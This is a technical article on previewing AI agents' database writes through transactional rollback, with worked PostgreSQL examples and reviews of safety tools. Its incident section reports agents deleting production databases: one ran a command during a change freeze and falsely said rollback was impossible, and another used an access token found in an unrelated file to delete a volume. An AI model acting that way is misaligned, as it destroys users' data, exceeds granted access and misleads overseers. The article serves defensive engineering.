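# Dry-run and rollback previews for database writes issued by AI agents: what they catch and what they miss

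## What a rollback preview is and why agents' database writes need one

A rollback preview shows what a change to a database will do before the change becomes permanent. Software runs the real statement inside a transaction (a group of operations that take effect together or not at all), records which rows changed, and then undoes the changes. A person reads the result and decides whether to run the statement again and keep the changes. Database administrators have long done something like this by hand. More recently, rollback previews have been used with AI agents, which are language models that act through tools, in this case by sending statements to a database.

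Suppose that someone asks an agent to clear the test accounts out of an online shop's database. The agent proposes this:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
```

The software between the agent and the database executes the statement and finds that it has deleted 212 rows from the customers table, including a real customer named Testa and everyone with an address at a record shop called Greatest Hits. Another 1,340 rows are gone from the orders table, which the statement does not mention. The software rolls back the deletions and shows the person the list. No data is lost, and the person can now reject a statement that had looked reasonable.

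Preview software can intercept an agent's database writes because the agent has no database connection of its own. The model produces text, and a surrounding program finds tool requests in that text and carries them out. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes a simple version of this arrangement. The agent has a tool named `run`, which passes a statement to the database, a second tool that lists the tables and other objects, and a third for reporting back. A driver, the library that implements the database's network protocol, sends each statement to the server. A preview sits between `run` and the driver. It holds the statement back, tries it out, and lets it through only after approval.

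### Transactions, foreign keys and triggers

The usual example of a transaction is a bank payment. In *Transactions*, a chapter of the manual for the open-source database PostgreSQL, a program moves $100 from Alice to Bob in four updates. Two change their balances, and two change the totals of their bank branches. A crash after the first update would take the money from Alice without giving it to Bob. The program therefore sends BEGIN before the updates and COMMIT after them. The commit makes all four permanent, and the database logs them to disk before it reports the transaction complete. If the program finds before committing that Alice's balance has gone negative, it can send ROLLBACK instead, and the database cancels every update since BEGIN.

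Until a transfer between two branches is committed, everyone else normally sees the old balances. Otherwise, a colleague totalling the branches at that moment might count the money as gone from one branch but not yet arrived at the other. A rollback preview relies on the same protection, which lets it delete 212 customers from a live database while the shop's website goes on reading their records. However, some databases offer a "read uncommitted" setting, and a session that uses it can see a preview's changes before they are undone.

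The preview software also has to open the transaction explicitly. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, without BEGIN each statement runs in its own transaction and commits as soon as it succeeds. By the time the program receives the count of deleted rows, the deletion has been committed and can't be rolled back. Some client libraries send BEGIN and COMMIT automatically, so anyone building a preview needs to know what their library does.

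The orders in the example disappeared because of a foreign key, a column whose values point to rows in another table. Each order, for instance, might carry the number of the customer who placed it. IBM's *Using the ON DELETE CASCADE Option* explains that the server by default refuses to delete a row while other tables still refer to it. If the designer of the tables chose ON DELETE CASCADE, the server deletes the referring rows as well. Such a change in a related table is called a cascade. In the worked example in Neon's *DELETE CASCADE*, a one-line deletion of a department also removes its employees. The text of the DELETE doesn't show that this will happen, and somebody may have chosen the option years earlier.

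Triggers, which are equally hard to see from outside, are code stored in the database that runs automatically when rows change, for example to write a line in an audit log or correct a stock count. CYBERTEC explains that a row-level trigger fires for every modified row, while a statement-level trigger fires once. In the example, a row-level trigger on the customers table would run 212 times. Executing the statement sets off both cascades and triggers, so a preview can show their changes if the software checks more than the table named in the statement.

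### Three procedures that go by the name of dry run

A dry run is any procedure that reports what an operation would do without leaving its effects in place. The report can come from a model's prediction, the database's own estimate, or actual execution, and these differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence.

A prediction takes the least work. The agent can describe what its statement will do, or another model can simulate the system that would receive it. ToolEmu, a safety benchmark that Kaya and colleagues cite, uses a language model to emulate tool execution. Prediction never touches the database, and it works even for actions that can't be undone. But it relies on whatever information the model has about the tables and their contents, so it can't account for Greatest Hits unless the model has been given the customer list.

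PostgreSQL's EXPLAIN command shows the plan for carrying out a statement, including an estimated number of rows. *Using EXPLAIN*, in the PostgreSQL manual, gives an example in which the planner estimates 7,000 rows for a condition that selects exactly 7,000 of 10,000. The manual still describes the estimate as approximate, and anyone who repeats the example may get a slightly different number, because the planner uses statistics from a random sample of the table. A bigger problem for approving a deletion is that even an exact count doesn't identify the customers who would be deleted, and the plan for a DELETE omits the rows that a cascade would delete from other tables.

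PostgreSQL's *EXPLAIN* manual page prominently warns that EXPLAIN ANALYZE runs the statement, with its usual side effects, instead of only estimating its row counts. The command then displays the actual counts next to the estimates. The manual recommends sending BEGIN first and ROLLBACK afterwards to get these figures without altering any data. This is a simple form of rollback preview, and it has nothing to do with AI. In *Explain Analyze (Rollback off) Suggestion*, a discussion of whether the command should be able to roll itself back, the PostgreSQL developer Tom Lane said people were already wrapping it in BEGIN and ROLLBACK by hand. He rather liked the idea of an option but firmly opposed changing the default.

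Preview software for agents builds on the old habit of running a statement in a transaction and then rolling it back. It adds a record of the changed rows and a pause for approval. Because the statement runs on the real data, the result doesn't depend on anyone's assumptions about that data. However, the database has to execute the statement, and the preview can undo only what the database's own rollback can undo.

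### Three production databases, deleted and recovered

Three incidents between July 2025 and April 2026 did much to raise public concern about agents' access to databases. In all three, the data was recovered by means other than a database transaction.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-as-a-service community SaaStr, was building an app with the agent of Replit, a platform where users create software by describing it. Although he had declared a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the production database, which by SaaStr's count held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent explained that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission. In this app, that shell command starts Drizzle, a library that compares the table definitions in the app's code with the database and alters the database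 to match. 80 Level also quotes the agent as saying it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle had reported "No changes detected".

That account is weak evidence that `db:push` deleted the data. A model composed it afterwards, and in it the database already appeared empty when the agent ran the command. There is better evidence for how the agent reached production data. Replit was using a single database for preview, testing and production, and its chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged in a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025) that the agent had deleted production data from the development side.

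The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin soon reported that the rollback had worked. Replit's rollback returns the whole app, including database changes, to an earlier checkpoint, according to company documentation quoted by The Stack (2025). Unlike a transaction rollback, it can undo changes that have already become permanent. Replit afterwards began to separate development databases from production ones.

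The second deletion took place on the evening of 26 February 2026. Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was moving another website to Amazon's cloud with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He was using Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a list of what exists in a state file. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform on the new one treated the existing infrastructure as absent and started to create it all again. Grigorev saw a long list of resources that made no sense to him and stopped the operation.

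Grigorev then told the agent to delete only the duplicates, while he copied his Terraform archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked the archive, which put in place a state file describing the live course platform. It then said it would run `terraform destroy`, because removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead. The command deleted the database, the network around it, the load balancers and the automated snapshots. The database was PostgreSQL, as he says in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and one of its tables held 1,943,200 rows. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see in his own console and restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

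Of the three stories, this one is the best evidence for previews. Grigorev stopped one Terraform operation that evening after seeing a list of its effects, but he approved `terraform destroy` when all he had was the agent's plausible reason for running it. A list of what that command would remove, based on the state file then in place, would have included the production database. This is a single anecdote, and a tired person may also approve a list without reading it carefully. Still, Grigorev drew much the same lesson, and the agent now only generates plans, which he reviews before running the commands himself.

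PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database on 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Its agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in staging, the environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a `volumeDelete` web request to the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production database. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* (Jacobs, 2026) quotes the agent's later explanation that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging. As far as PocketOS knew, the token should not have been able to delete volumes. Its founder, Jer Crane, said in a passage quoted by The Daily WTF that the company had created the token to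 add and remove web domains.

The first reports, written before the recovery, described some of the loss as permanent. In Jacobs's account, the newest usable backup was three months old, and Crane was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company has recovered the database and the customer has all its data back. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" whether or not a customer has set up any, and Kaya and colleagues also attribute the recovery to the provider's own backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) says the data was recovered "apparently in full" and reproduces Crane's announcement of 27 April. Railway's dashboard had always delayed volume deletions for 48 hours in case users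 changed their minds, but its API, the interface for programs, deleted volumes immediately until Railway added a delay there too.

### Commands that never reach the preview

A rollback preview on the SQL connection would not have caught `terraform destroy` or `volumeDelete`, because neither is a SQL statement. Both went to a cloud provider's control interface, which removed the server or disk the database ran on, and a database transaction does not cover the deletion of the database's own disk. Kaya and colleagues, who later measured agents' mistakes in the database engine itself, place all three incidents in the platform and infrastructure layer.

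The Replit case is less clear-cut. Drizzle changes a database by sending it SQL, but it opens its own connection, so a preview inside the agent's `run` tool would have missed those statements. If every connection to the database had to go through a proxy, the proxy could have intercepted them, though whether it would have shown anything alarming depends on what Drizzle sent.

So the incidents do not show that previews would have saved anybody's data. The remedies were a narrower token and a delayed deletion for PocketOS, and a separate production database for Replit's users. But the DataTalks.Club and PocketOS agents each acted on a wrong expectation of what a command would affect, and an agent can make the same kind of error with a WHERE clause in SQL. In that case, a preview can show someone the rows actually affected before the change is permanent.

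A preview can do this only for commands that pass through it. An agent with a shell, a cloud token or a database password from a configuration file can bypass it, even without trying to evade anything. The PocketOS agent, for example, was attempting a repair. Kaya and colleagues blocked such routes in their experiments by running the agent from a process that had no shell. In production, the corresponding precaution is to give the database credentials only to the preview software and to keep infrastructure tokens off any machine that the agent can search.

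## Running a proposed write and recording its effects

The preview software has to run each write it receives without leaving changes behind and, before the rollback, record enough for a person to judge the write. Recording the effects is harder than running the write. For a DELETE, PostgreSQL returns a single row count, which can leave out most of the deleted rows.

A few weeks later, the agent in the online shop example proposes the same statement, `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`. It still matches 212 of the shop's 10,000 customers, of which 175 are test accounts and 37 are real people. These 212 customers now have 1,460 orders, 120 more than before, because the shop's automated tests keep placing orders. The foreign key from orders to customers uses `ON DELETE CASCADE`, and a row-level trigger adds a row to the `customer_audit` table for each deleted customer.

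### Reading the statement before running it

The wrapper, the part of the preview software that holds the database connection, must first identify the type of each statement. Interdict, a safety layer for agents that use PostgreSQL, parses each statement into a PostgreSQL syntax tree with a library named pglast, because searching the text for the word DELETE is unreliable. The word can appear in a comment or a product description, and a statement that begins with EXPLAIN ANALYZE looks like a request for information but deletes rows if a DELETE follows.

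The wrapper reads the command, the target table and any WHERE clause from the tree. It must accept only a single statement, and reject any that could end the surrounding transaction. Reads can skip the preview, but INSERT, UPDATE, DELETE and MERGE statements must go through it. Schema changes such as DROP TABLE need separate rules because only some databases can roll them back.

Some statements are not worth running even in a preview. Interdict refuses an UPDATE without a WHERE clause, because it would change every row, and returns a reason and a suggested fix so that the agent can try again. Deleting a single row by its ID can still cascade to other rows, as with Neon's department and its employees. Before a wrapper skips the preview for a single-row statement, it should at least check whether the table has triggers or cascading foreign keys, which PostgreSQL lists in its system catalogs.

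### Executing the statement

The wrapper opens a transaction and sets its limits:

```sql
BEGIN ISOLATION LEVEL REPEATABLE READ;
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '500ms';
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '5s';
```

The two time limits keep a preview from delaying the shop's other work for long. Under `lock_timeout`, PostgreSQL cancels a statement that has waited half a second for a lock, for example on a row that another transaction is changing. Under `statement_timeout`, it cancels any statement that runs for more than five seconds. Both limits are adjustable, and `SET LOCAL` confines them to this transaction. If either limit stops the preview, the reviewer needs to know that there is no result, because an empty list of changes could make the statement look harmless.

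REPEATABLE READ fixes the transaction's view of other users' changes at its first query. In PostgreSQL's default mode, each statement sees whatever others have committed by the time it starts, so an order that another user places during the preview could look like an effect of the DELETE. The stricter mode prevents this, but if someone changes one of the 212 customers after the transaction has fixed its view, PostgreSQL stops the DELETE with an error and the wrapper has to start again.

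Next comes the agent's statement, with one line added by the wrapper:

```sql
DELETE FROM customers
WHERE email LIKE '%test%'
RETURNING customer_id, name, email;
```

A RETURNING clause makes a data-modifying statement return the rows it changed, much as a SELECT would. PostgreSQL's *Returning Data from Modified Rows* explains that a DELETE returns the contents of the deleted rows. The wrapper therefore receives 212 names and addresses from the DELETE itself and doesn't have to work out separately which rows the condition matched.

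An UPDATE is less informative by default, because RETURNING gives only the new contents of each row. PostgreSQL 18 lets the wrapper ask for both versions:

```sql
UPDATE customers SET email = lower(email)
WHERE email <> lower(email)
RETURNING customer_id, old.email AS email_before,
          new.email AS email_after;
```

In earlier versions, the wrapper has to read the old values before it runs the UPDATE. Having both old and new values also helps a reviewer tell new rows from overwritten ones after an INSERT with an ON CONFLICT DO UPDATE clause, which overwrites a row if one with the same key already exists. The old values are normally empty for a new row and filled in for an overwritten one. Some databases also have a rule that turns a DELETE into an UPDATE, for instance to mark a customer as inactive and keep the record. The DELETE may then return new values for the row, which shows that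 the row is still there.

If a trigger on the target table changes a row before the database stores it, RETURNING gives the changed row. For example, if an agent sets a price to 9.999 and a trigger rounds it to 10.00, the reviewer sees 10.00, the value the database would store.

### Changes in other tables

PostgreSQL reports the deletion as `DELETE 212`, the number of rows the statement removed from customers. This count omits the 1,460 orders, which PostgreSQL deletes through separate statements. As Tessl's guide to triggers explains, PostgreSQL enforces foreign keys through internal triggers, and for each deleted customer one of these issues its own DELETE against the orders table. The audit trigger likewise issues its own INSERT. PostgreSQL doesn't add the rows affected by these inner statements to the outer statement's count, and RETURNING covers only the table that the outer statement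 names.

PostgreSQL does keep a tally of all these changes, in a view named `pg_stat_xact_user_tables`. The wrapper can query it before rolling back:

```sql
SELECT relname, n_tup_ins, n_tup_upd, n_tup_del
FROM pg_stat_xact_user_tables
WHERE n_tup_ins + n_tup_upd + n_tup_del > 0;
```

```text
    relname     | n_tup_ins | n_tup_upd | n_tup_del
----------------+-----------+-----------+-----------
 customers      |         0 |         0 |       212
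 orders         |         0 |         0 |      1460
 customer_audit |       212 |         0 |         0
```

The three number columns count inserted, updated and deleted rows. According to PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System*, the views for the current transaction update continuously. Most of PostgreSQL's other activity statistics would be useless here because they lag behind and leave out transactions still in progress. A wrapper that reuses connections should still read the view both before and after the DELETE and subtract the first counts from the second, because the view may include counts that the session has not yet passed on from its previous transaction.

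The figures depend on a server setting, `track_counts`. If an administrator has turned it off, the view shows no changes, and a wrapper that relies on the view alone would report that the DELETE affected nothing. Comparing the view with the reply to the statement catches this, because a reply of `DELETE 212` means the customers table can't have a count of zero. The counters also record each action rather than the net result. If a trigger updates the same stock figure three times, the view shows three updates, although only one row is different at the end.

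Even accurate counters don't identify a single order. For that, the wrapper can compare the table before and after the deletion:

```sql
-- before the DELETE
CREATE TEMP TABLE orders_before AS SELECT * FROM orders;

-- after the DELETE
SELECT * FROM orders_before
EXCEPT
SELECT * FROM orders;
```

EXCEPT returns the rows of the first query that are absent from the second, which here are the 1,460 deleted orders. Swapping the two queries returns rows that are new or have changed. The rollback also removes the temporary copy. Until then, the copy appears in the per-table counters as thousands of inserted rows, so the wrapper must exclude it from the report.

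SafeAgentDB, a Python package for developers who build agents into their products, tries an agent's changes in a sandbox and lists the differences as a standard step before anything reaches production. Its examples include an agent setting a task's status to `yolo_swag` instead of `done`, and a balance of -500. A row count would be the same whether these values were right or wrong, so only comparing the values can reveal such errors.

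Copying the orders table is quick for a small shop but impractical for a table with half a billion rows. The wrapper can list cascaded deletions without a copy by waiting until the rollback restores the orders, then fetching those that belong to the 212 customer IDs it got from RETURNING. If it finds 1,460, they account for the whole count. If it finds fewer, a trigger may have deleted other orders too. This doesn't work for values that a trigger has changed. The rollback discards the new values, so the wrapper has to read them while the transaction is still open.

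### Deferred checks and the rollback

A database can postpone some of its checks until commit. PostgreSQL's *SET CONSTRAINTS* distinguishes between immediate constraints, which the database checks at the end of each statement, and deferred ones, which it checks only when the transaction commits. Designers defer constraints when a change needs several statements and the data is inconsistent in between. Because a preview never commits, it would skip the deferred checks unless made to run them, and could show a normal-looking list of changes for a statement that is bound to fail.

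Suppose the shop also has a table of loyalty cards, which refers to customers through a deferred foreign key without a cascade. The DELETE succeeds and returns its 212 rows, although some of the cards now belong to nobody. The wrapper can expose the problem with one more command:

```sql
SET CONSTRAINTS ALL IMMEDIATE;
```

This applies to changes the transaction has already made, so PostgreSQL runs the outstanding checks immediately. For the loyalty cards, the command fails with an error, as the commit would have. NOT NULL and CHECK constraints don't need this because PostgreSQL never defers them.

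The command also runs deferred constraint triggers, which would otherwise run at the end of the transaction. These triggers can change rows, so the wrapper should read the per-table counters both before and after the command. It needs the earlier reading because, if the command causes an error, PostgreSQL rejects further queries until the transaction, or the part of it that failed, is rolled back.

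Forcing the checks can produce a false alarm. If the agent's next statement would move the loyalty cards to another account, the deletion fails in the preview even though the two statements would pass the checks together. The software then has to preview both statements in one transaction, and the reviewer has to approve them as a pair.

Now the wrapper can roll back and make sure that the rollback happened:

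```sql
SELECT pg_current_xact_id();      -- returns 84213
ROLLBACK;
SELECT pg_xact_status('84213');   -- returns aborted
```

The first line gets the transaction's number, and the last checks its outcome. If the result is `committed`, the preview has actually deleted the customers and someone needs to know at once. If the network fails around the time of the rollback, the wrapper can also use the number to look up the outcome from a new connection.

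A simpler but less conclusive check is to find the wrapper's session in `pg_stat_activity`, the PostgreSQL view that lists every session. Its state should change from "idle in transaction" to "idle" after a rollback, but it would also do so after a commit. The view is better suited to finding a preview whose wrapper has stopped responding, leaving the transaction open and its locks in place.

### The reviewer's report

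With these results, the software can put together a report like this one:

```text
Statement        DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'
Outcome          Succeeded in preview; deferred checks passed
Rollback         Confirmed (transaction 84213 aborted)

Table             Before   Inserted   Updated   Deleted    After
customers         10,000          0         0       212    9,788
orders            58,300          0         0     1,460   56,840
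customer_audit    40,118        212         0         0   40,330

Email domain            Customers deleted   Orders deleted
shop-test.example                     175            1,069
greatesthits.example                   21              248
16 other domains                       16              143

Full lists: 212 customers, 1,460 orders, 212 audit rows
```

The software cannot identify which customers are real. It only grouped the returned rows by email domain, so the reviewer has to notice that a record shop is not a test account. The procedure also cannot determine whether the shop wants these customers removed.

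The report needs the grouping or the full list. A post on DEV Community about dry runs for agents recommends reporting the number of affected rows, their IDs or a sample of them, and the values before and after. A sample is risky here because ten of the 212 customers picked at random would have about a one-in-seven chance of all being test accounts. The first ten by ID could be worse, since a shop often creates its test accounts before it has any customers.

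After approval, the wrapper runs the statement it has stored. The DEV Community post rightly warns against letting the model write new SQL at this point. The reviewer has approved only the effects of the stored statement, and a new one might differ from it by a single character in the WHERE clause.

### Estimates and counts as cheaper methods

Running a deletion and rolling it back takes the database a lot of work, and there are quicker ways to estimate how many rows it would delete. One is the planner's estimate from EXPLAIN, which can be rough for a pattern such as `%test%`. With default settings, PostgreSQL keeps about a hundred sample values for a column of mostly different email addresses, and the planner tests the pattern against those. If three of them match, it estimates that about 300 of the 10,000 customers will match, and if two match, it estimates about 200.

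pg_savior (2026), an extension that runs inside the PostgreSQL server, uses such estimates to stop dangerous statements. It blocks any DELETE or UPDATE without a WHERE clause. Administrators can also set a row limit, which is off by default, and the extension then refuses statements whose estimate exceeds it. The check takes place after PostgreSQL has made its plan and before it touches a row. As the source code of pg_savior shows, the figure comes from the step beneath the deletion in the plan, because the deletion step itself normally has an estimate of zero.

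In one of pg_savior's tests, the limit is 10 rows and the extension blocks an UPDATE that it estimates will affect 1,000. The table has only 994 rows because the test has deleted six since PostgreSQL last gathered statistics. The discrepancy doesn't matter with a limit of 10, but if the shop had set a limit of 250, an estimate of 300 would block the deletion of 212 customers and an estimate of 200 would allow it. In *pg_savior*, viggy28 recommends refreshing the statistics first for recently changed tables and describes the extension as not ready for production.

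pg_savior is cheap and catches the crudest mistakes. Its purpose, as viggy28 puts it, is to make a destructive statement require "one extra deliberate keystroke", and any session can switch the checks off for an intentional bulk change. That suits a person who has forgotten a WHERE clause. It is weaker protection against an agent that is confident in the wrong deletion and is free to change its own session's settings.

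A count with the same condition is exact:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%';
```

This returns 212 without deleting anything or locking the customers' rows. If the wrapper also selects the names and addresses, the 37 real people are as easy to spot as they are in the rollback preview. So an ordinary SELECT may be all a reviewer needs to catch a mistake in the WHERE clause of a simple deletion.

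However, a SELECT shows only what its author thought to check. The author could also count these customers' orders and get 1,460, but would have to know about the foreign key and every other table that refers to customers or orders. A count also doesn't run the triggers. A trigger that fires before a deletion can cancel it for some rows, perhaps to protect customers with unpaid invoices, so the DELETE would remove fewer than 212 customers. The SELECT also would not show that the loyalty cards would make the commit fail.

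Joins are another source of error. Suppose the agent's DELETE joins customers to orders to remove every customer who has ordered a certain product. A customer who has ordered it three times appears in three rows of the join, so COUNT(*) returns three for that customer, but the DELETE removes only one row. The SELECT version of the statement therefore has to count distinct customers.

EXPLAIN ANALYZE executes the statement, so it isn't one of the lightweight methods. It gives an exact count for the target table and the time spent in each trigger, which would at least be a sign of the cascade. But PostgreSQL discards the rows that the statement would return, so there are no names to review, and the output omits deferred constraint triggers.

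| Method | Executes the DELETE? | Result for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| EXPLAIN | No | About 200 or 300 customers |
| SELECT COUNT(*) | No | 212 customers |
| EXPLAIN ANALYZE | Yes | 212 customers, and time spent in triggers |
| Rollback preview | Yes | 212 customers by name, 1,460 orders, 212 audit rows |

Other tools check a statement without connecting to the live database. For example, boringSQL's dryrun checks SQL against a saved description of the tables and their statistics. It can alert an agent to a column that doesn't exist, or to a proposed schema change that would lock a table with four million rows. A rollback preview would reveal that lock only by taking it. But the saved description doesn't contain the rows, so dryrun can't reveal that Greatest Hits is about to lose its accounts.

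The methods work well in sequence. A wrapper can immediately reject a DELETE without a WHERE clause, then use the estimate to decide whether a preview would be too large to run on the live database, and execute only the writes that pass both checks.

### Interdict, a working design

Interdict partly follows this order. Its developers describe version 0.1.0 as a developer preview and advise against treating it as a recipe for production. An agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools, and calls its `run_query` tool instead of accessing the database directly. Interdict parses the statement, checks it against a policy file, and simulates it only if it is a risky write. To simulate a write, it runs the statement in a transaction and rolls it back, with limits on both running time and waiting for locks.

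In one of the documented examples, an update to account number 1 runs immediately. A deletion of every account with a balance below 2,000 first triggers a yes-or-no prompt stating that it would delete 19 rows. When an agent has written the statement, Interdict holds it until an operator approves it with a secret token. The agent is never supposed to see the token, so the operator has to store it where the agent can't read it.

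Interdict also records each write it allows so that an operator can reverse it later. Like Replit's rollback, this undoes changes that have already been committed. Other people may have acted on those changes in the meantime, and Interdict checks for conflicts before it restores the old rows. Its developers list cascades, calls to outside systems and used-up sequence numbers as limits on what it can reverse. By default, it blocks any write that it can't record well enough to undo safely.

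The approval prompt shows much less than the report above. For a deletion of all active clients, it shows the statement, the row count (2,300,000) and a note that the write is reversible, which is plenty for a reviewer to stop a mistake of this size. But in the shop example, the reviewer would see something like "212 rows", about what one might expect from deleting test accounts, and nothing about the 37 real people. The developers promise an exact count of affected rows but don't say whether it includes cascades.

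The developers' assurance to users that "Nothing touched the database until you said yes" is true only of permanent changes. To get an exact count of 2,300,000 rows, the simulation has to delete them and roll the deletion back, and the developers acknowledge elsewhere that it takes locks while it does so.

Interdict's published speed figures cover the gate, which parses each statement and applies the policy in memory, but not the simulation. The gate takes a median of 2.6 microseconds to decide on a statement it has seen before and 166 microseconds for a new one, and Interdict's developers measured practically no delay compared with a direct connection. A simulation takes as long as the statement itself takes to run, up to the time limit, and an approved statement then has to run again.

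The accuracy figures also come from the developers. Interdict blocked all 40 dangerous statements in their tests and allowed all 18 safe ones. This is encouraging for such a young project, but the test sets are small, and the people who wrote the policy also chose the statements. Even if the 40 had been a random sample of dangerous SQL, a perfect score would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 7 percent. The tests also measure only the software's decisions, not whether a person who reads "212 rows" at the prompt would stop the deletion.

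## Which mistakes a preview exposes

An accurate preview lists every row that a statement would change, but someone still has to decide whether those are the right rows. Many mistakes are obvious to anyone who reads the list, while others produce a list that looks correct to a reader who doesn't know the purpose of the change.

### Mistakes that are visible in the result

The crudest mistake is a missing condition. An agent that means to unsubscribe one customer from a newsletter might leave out the WHERE clause and unsubscribe everyone, and the preview then reports 10,000 changed rows in a table of 10,000. A rule against statements without a WHERE clause would stop this too. But a statement can have a WHERE clause and still lack the condition that matters:

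```sql
DELETE FROM orders
USING customers
WHERE customers.email LIKE '%test%';
```

If an agent tries to delete the orders of test accounts but forgets to link each order to its customer, PostgreSQL pairs every order with every test customer. As long as at least one test customer exists, it deletes all the orders in the shop. In a shop with 58,300 orders, the preview shows 58,300 deletions. A join on the wrong column can also select too many rows, but on a smaller scale. If the agent matches two tables by postcode instead of customer number, it may change 900 rows for a request that concerned about 30. To notice this, the reviewer needs at least a rough idea of how many rows should change.

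An unexpected cascade is easier to see, since the report contains a table that the statement doesn't mention.

A preview reports a constraint violation as an error, so the agent can correct the statement before a person spends time on it. This doesn't protect any data, because the database would have rejected the real statement too. In a job that commits several steps separately, a preview can also reveal, before the first three steps are committed, that the fourth will fail.

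PostgreSQL treats a statement that matches no rows as a success. If the shop spells an order status `canceled` and the agent searches for `cancelled`, PostgreSQL returns `UPDATE 0`, and an agent that looks only for errors may report that the job is done. A preview that shows zero rows exposes this mistake, although a zero can also mean that a colleague has already made the change.

### Mistakes that look right

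Suppose someone asks the agent to mark order 42 as shipped and it marks order 24. The preview shows one order changing from paid to shipped, as expected, but the reviewer can catch the error by comparing the order number with the request. This check isn't possible when the request doesn't identify records by number. If the shop asks the agent to erase the data of the 12 customers who requested deletion, and the agent picks the wrong 12, the reviewer needs the customers' original emails to catch the mistake.

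Wrong values can be just as hard to notice. An agent that should raise prices by 10 percent might multiply them by 1.01, which changes an item's price from €20.00 to €20.20. Both prices are plausible, so the reviewer has to calculate the percentage change to catch the error, unless the software adds a column showing it.

If an agent runs a clean-up meant for the staging database against production, the preview shows a long list of deletions, which is what a reviewer expects from a clean-up. The preview should therefore include the server and database names, which the wrapper should get from its own connection, not from the agent's description. The table totals are another clue, as a staging database is unlikely to hold 58,300 orders.

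In the hardest cases, the request itself is wrong. A user might list the five tables that an application uses and tell the agent to remove everything else, forgetting that the database also holds a backup copy of the orders. An accurate preview shows that the agent will delete the backup, but the user may take this as confirmation that the agent has understood the request.

### Automatic checks

Software can test some of the results before anyone reads them, most simply with a row limit. A limit inside a preview can use the exact number of changes in every table, while the limit in pg_savior relies on estimates. A limit of 200 customers would stop the example deletion and a limit of 250 would allow it, so the person making the request should set the number before seeing the agent's statement. A separate limit of zero is useful for tables the task has no reason to touch.

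Other checks compare the data before and after the change. Suppose the shop's customers can hold store credit, and the agent has to merge duplicate accounts. Each duplicate has the number of the main account in a column named `merged_into`. The agent proposes to add the duplicates' credit to the main accounts and then empty the duplicates:

```sql
UPDATE customers AS main
SET credit = main.credit + dup.credit
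FROM customers AS dup
WHERE dup.merged_into = main.customer_id;

UPDATE customers SET credit = 0
WHERE merged_into IS NOT NULL;
```

There are 40 main accounts and 41 duplicates, because one customer has two duplicates. PostgreSQL correctly reports 40 changed rows for the first statement and 41 for the second. But when several rows match the same target row in an UPDATE like the first, PostgreSQL uses only one of them. The customer whose two duplicates hold €20 and €5 therefore receives only one of these amounts, and the second statement wipes out both.

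The wrapper can catch this by running one query before the first statement and again after the second:

```sql
SELECT sum(credit) FROM customers;
-- before: 18400.00
-- after:  18395.00
```

Merging accounts shouldn't change the total, so the missing €5 is enough to reject the job. Since the preview runs in REPEATABLE READ mode, a colleague granting credit at the same moment can't cause the difference. The check would miss an agent moving all the credit to the wrong customers, because the total would still be correct.

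A check for orphaned rows looks for records that refer to something that no longer exists. Foreign keys prevent orphaned rows, but some links between tables exist only in an application's code. Without a foreign key, deleting 212 customers could leave their product reviews in the database, and PostgreSQL would not raise an error. The wrapper can count orphaned reviews before and after the deletion. It needs both counts because an old database may well contain a few already.

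Whoever maintains the tables should write these checks, because an agent that writes both the statement and its check can repeat the same misunderstanding in each.

### What a small sample can hide

A preview may show only a few of the affected rows to keep the report short. In the shop example, the one-in-seven chance that a random sample of ten misses all 37 real customers comes from multiplying the probabilities for each row. The first must be one of the 175 test accounts among the 212 customers, the second must be one of the remaining 174, and so on:

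```text
175/212 × 174/211 × 173/210 × … × 166/203 ≈ 0.140
```

A sample of 20 would reduce the chance from 14 percent to 1.8 percent, which may seem good enough.

However, 37 bad rows out of 212 is a large share. If the deletion included only three real customers, a random sample of ten rows would miss all of them 86 percent of the time, and the reviewer would have to read 134 rows for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Random samples are therefore least likely to expose the error in a statement that is almost right. Sorting the preview by total spending, highest first, works better because real customers should appear at the top, provided that the test accounts haven't recorded large fake purchases.

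### The agents in the Kaya study

Kaya and colleagues measured how often agents make these kinds of mistakes. They develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and sell a commercial product, so they have an interest in the subject. They registered their hypotheses and decision rules in October 2026, before the main runs. They did not test previews, so everything below about what a preview would have shown is inference.

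In a part of the study that used no AI, the researchers ran 22 scripted mistakes on PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite under different permissions and filters. One was a staging clean-up aimed at production. Neither restricted permissions nor a filter for dangerous patterns stopped it on any of the three engines where the researchers could compare the two, because it made ordinary row changes that the account was allowed to make. A preview wouldn't have stopped it automatically either, but it could have shown a reviewer the name of the production database. In the same tests, the backup set-ups that the vendors recommend recovered every protected row.

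The other part was 9,468 trials with live agents on nine engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite, ClickHouse, Cassandra, MongoDB, Valkey, Kafka and OpenSearch. A further 2,916 trials on three related engines gave similar results. The agents used six small open-weight models, all run on one laptop. Five had between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and the sixth had 35 billion but used only about 3 billion at a time.

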